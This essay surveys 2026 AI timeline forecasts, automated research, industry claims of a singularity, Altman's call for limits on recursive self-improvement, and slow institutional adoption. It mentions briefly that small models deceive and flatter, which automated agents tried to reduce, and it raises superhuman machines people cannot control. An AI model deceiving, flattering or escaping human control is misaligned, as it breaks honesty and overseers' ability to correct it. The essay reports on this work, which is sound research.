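Machines are better at some parts of research than others. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

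Each of those ten failures was measurable, so an agent could try many methods and keep the one with the best score. Much research can't be scored this way. A team deciding how to spend the next six months has to judge which proposals are most promising before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this ability with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would reach 60% or higher about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

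These results somewhat weaken the case for a fast loop. If people have to choose the projects because machines can't, that step limits all the others. But AI companies can replace some judgement with trial and error. If agents can test a hundred ideas for the price of one human project, it matters less that they can't tell in advance which are good, as long as there is enough computing power to test them. Testing more ideas to make up for poor judgement does, however, worsen the shortage of computing power.

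### Why forecasts range from 2027 to 2050

After METR's report, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved their forecasts much earlier. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Before the report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest among them, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

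They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated histories in which AI's contribution had already reached 1.7.

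The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high or AI's share is much less than 80%, several dates move later together. The straight-line method also assumes that machines will keep getting better at choosing research, which the *TASTE* results do not support. In the group's earlier model, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%. Either that model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and the group says it has not worked out why the model failed.

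The group's dates have moved earlier all year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began forecasting that milestone from how much AI speeds up programmers. It extrapolates the speed-up minus 1, since a speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help. If programmers went from 1.5 times their normal speed to twice, this figure would double from 0.5 to 1, and another doubling would bring them to three times their normal speed.

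A much larger panel expects a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century.

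Part of the gap exists because the forecasts concern different milestones. AI could take over AI research decades before it could take over some other occupation, such as psychotherapy, and that one occupation would delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before the year's most famous mathematical results and METR's report. But neither difference explains a gap of 20 years, because Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's.

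The rest of the disagreement is probably about the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If automated research quickly produces machines that can learn every other job, the date when AI research is automated largely determines the dates for other occupations. That won't hold if progress in each occupation depends on its own data, experience and rules. The panel's dates now look too late, given how much has changed since the spring. The earliest dates could still be wrong, because they require both high returns to research and enough computing for experiments.

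### Who says the singularity has begun

Several leaders of AI companies made the claim in 2026. Kahn collected most of the statements, and Sanders reports Altman's remarks in December.

| Speaker | When | Statement | Meaning of "singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January | "We have entered the singularity" | Not defined in the remark |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July | Agreed that it had begun | Not defined in the remark |
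| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October | It began this year | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By November | We are "in the foothills" | An approach to something still ahead |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December | We are "on the eve" of it | Models so much smarter than people that their effects are hard to foresee |

Clark's claim is the easiest to test. He attributed his definition to Vinge, but Vinge also expected superhuman machines that people could not control. Clark's version requires only that people struggle to keep up with science. Mathematicians already do, so his claim is true of at least one field. It is much less true of medicine. Sanders mentions a lung drug designed with AI, but the trial that began in September still needs 320 patients and 52 weeks.

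Altman seems to have placed the singularity in the present in July and in the near future in December, though no discovery in between explains the change. The word is loose enough that he could have believed the same things both times, which is a good reason to ask what a speaker expects to happen and by when. Hassabis has been more specific. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), he said in October that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever a human mind can, was two to three years away.

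All four men lead companies that need enormous sums to build data centres, and investors will be more willing to pay for them if they believe a singularity has begun. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark spoke. The founders of Stripe, who told their investors much the same thing in August, profit when people use AI to start businesses. These financial interests don't make the claims false, and the speakers see unreleased models that outsiders can't. But the interests do mean that their statements add little to measurements such as METR's.

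Anthropic's share filing deserves more weight than a podcast because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves, so "may imminently meet" is still a cautious phrase.

### Altman's call for limits

Along with his prediction, Altman warned that he is not very confident that nothing will go wrong for people if developers "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He called for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go. He also wants governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people, so that people can still understand and predict what will happen. He thinks this limit could be temporary, because he expects people to become smarter too.

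This is a striking position for the head of a company that would have to obey the limits. It could also suit OpenAI, since a rule that slows everyone down helps whoever is ahead. But people with different interests have asked for something similar. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to work out ways to manage the speed of AI development. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down first, followed by an international agreement.

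A limit on how intelligent AI can be relative to people would be hard to enforce because intelligence has no single scale. Models already surpass nearly everyone at mathematics but judge research proposals worse than experts do. A limit on the speed of research is more practical because inspectors could measure that speed roughly as METR did. But METR needed eleven weeks inside one company that chose to cooperate, and its estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

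Eth and Davidson also argue that AI progress driven by software alone would be harder to regulate. Most proposals for regulating AI rely on counting chips or the computing used in training, because both are hard to hide. If software alone could drive the loop, a developer could make dangerous progress without buying more chips. Regulators would have to track what companies discover and what their most capable internal models can do.

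As long as governments can still order AI companies to slow down, and the companies obey, a faster loop has not displaced people.

### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that faster AI research will transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them. They expect each stage to have its own speed limit, and the last to take decades. They cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and trained their workers differently.

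A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to connect it to patient records, decide who is liable for its mistakes and persuade doctors to trust it. The hospital does not finish this work any sooner if AI companies develop a better system in the meantime. Such delays explain how progress at Anthropic could double while American economic growth stayed near 2%, and they are a strong objection to the claim that human affairs in general have already passed a singularity.

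The objection is weaker against the loop itself. An AI company can use its own model for research the day the model is ready, without outside permission. Its researchers know how to use the tools and can change their working methods quickly. Mathematics changed within months for similar reasons, since a computer can check a proof and using a proof doesn't require rebuilding a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that powerful machines in a laboratory matter little until people use them. That is true of most benefits, but some uses don't depend on slow institutions. A thief can use an AI system to break into computer networks without retraining a workforce or waiting for an organization to approve a purchase. Very capable agents might also help with adoption, for example by rewriting a hospital's old software, though they could not decide who is liable.

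Slow institutions would give society more time to adapt, but governments are slow too. A parliament may need several years to agree on the limits Altman wants, while METR estimates that Anthropic already makes two years of progress in one year.
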